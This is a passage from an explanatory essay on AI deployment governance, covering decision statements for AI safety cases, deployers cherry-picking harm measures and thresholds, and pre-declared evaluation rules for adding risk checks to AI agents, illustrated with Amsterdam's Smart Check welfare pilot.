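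Barrett and colleagues suggest checking the statement by, for example, having the decision-maker defend the safety case without AI help or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. The statement should also explain why the organisation is making this decision rather than another. A manager might understand everything about which agent to buy without ever having asked whether an agent should pay invoices at all.

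The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one of them about an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They found that the method changed the design and the safety case as well as documenting them. But they haven't tested whether their checks distinguish people who understand a system from people who don't. The method also lets the decision-maker decide which gaps matter, so a manager who wants approval can record that a gap doesn't matter.

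### Choosing the measure and the threshold

The same problem affects any organisation that judges its own system. A deployer that chooses what counts as harm and how much is acceptable can make approval likely without falsifying any figures. The office's system, which wrongly harms 200 people a year, fails with a limit of 50 and passes with a limit of 250. Amsterdam could have reported only the share of wrong flags, the one measure out of four on which the first version of Smart Check treated non-Dutch applicants better than Dutch ones.

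Choosing which test counts after seeing the results is particularly risky. Suppose a bad system has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the deployer runs ten independent tests and reports only those the system passes, the system has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of passing at least one. Real tests often overlap, which lowers this figure, but a deployer can also choose among many thresholds and groups of users, which raises it.

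The simplest remedy is to set the rule in advance. Article 9(8) of the AI Act will require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops a detailed version for organisations that want to change an AI agent already in use, for example by adding a check that stops the agent when an action looks too risky. Before analysing the agent's past records, the organisation declares the most harm it will allow, the minimum success rate and how to count a task that the check interrupts.

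How the organisation scores interrupted tasks can change the result. If it gave them no penalty, a check that constantly stopped the agent would look ideal. If it assumed that stopping a task also undid any harm already done, the check would look safer than it is. Zhao and colleagues count an interrupted task as a failure and still count any harm done before the interruption.

The method also gives organisations a reason to keep good records. If an organisation records only that harm happened, and not whether it came before or after the point where the new check would have acted, the method has to allow for the worse possibility. In the experiments, this made the upper bound on possible harm up to two and a half times as high. Poor records would therefore make approval harder to get, whereas under a looser process missing information often works in the organisation's favour.

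Fixing the rule first stops a deployer from moving the limit later, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start, so someone else has to review it. Zhao and colleagues mention insurers and auditors as well as the deployer. An insurer has a good reason to be strict if injured people can claim, because it pays for the harm. But where a wrongly jailed defendant can't sue over a risk score, no insurer loses money or has a reason to object. Regulators can object even when injured people can't sue, although Barez warns that companies could shape the outside evaluations to their own benefit.

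The people at risk could also review the limit themselves. Amsterdam's Participation Council of benefit recipients and their advocates would have suited this role, but the city piloted Smart Check against its advice. If the council could have set the acceptable number of needless investigations before the pilot, or refused the pilot, its members would have had something close to consent without giving every applicant a veto. Such a council could also block a system that would have spared the people it represents needless investigations, so it would need to see the caseworkers' error rates as well as the model's before it voted.
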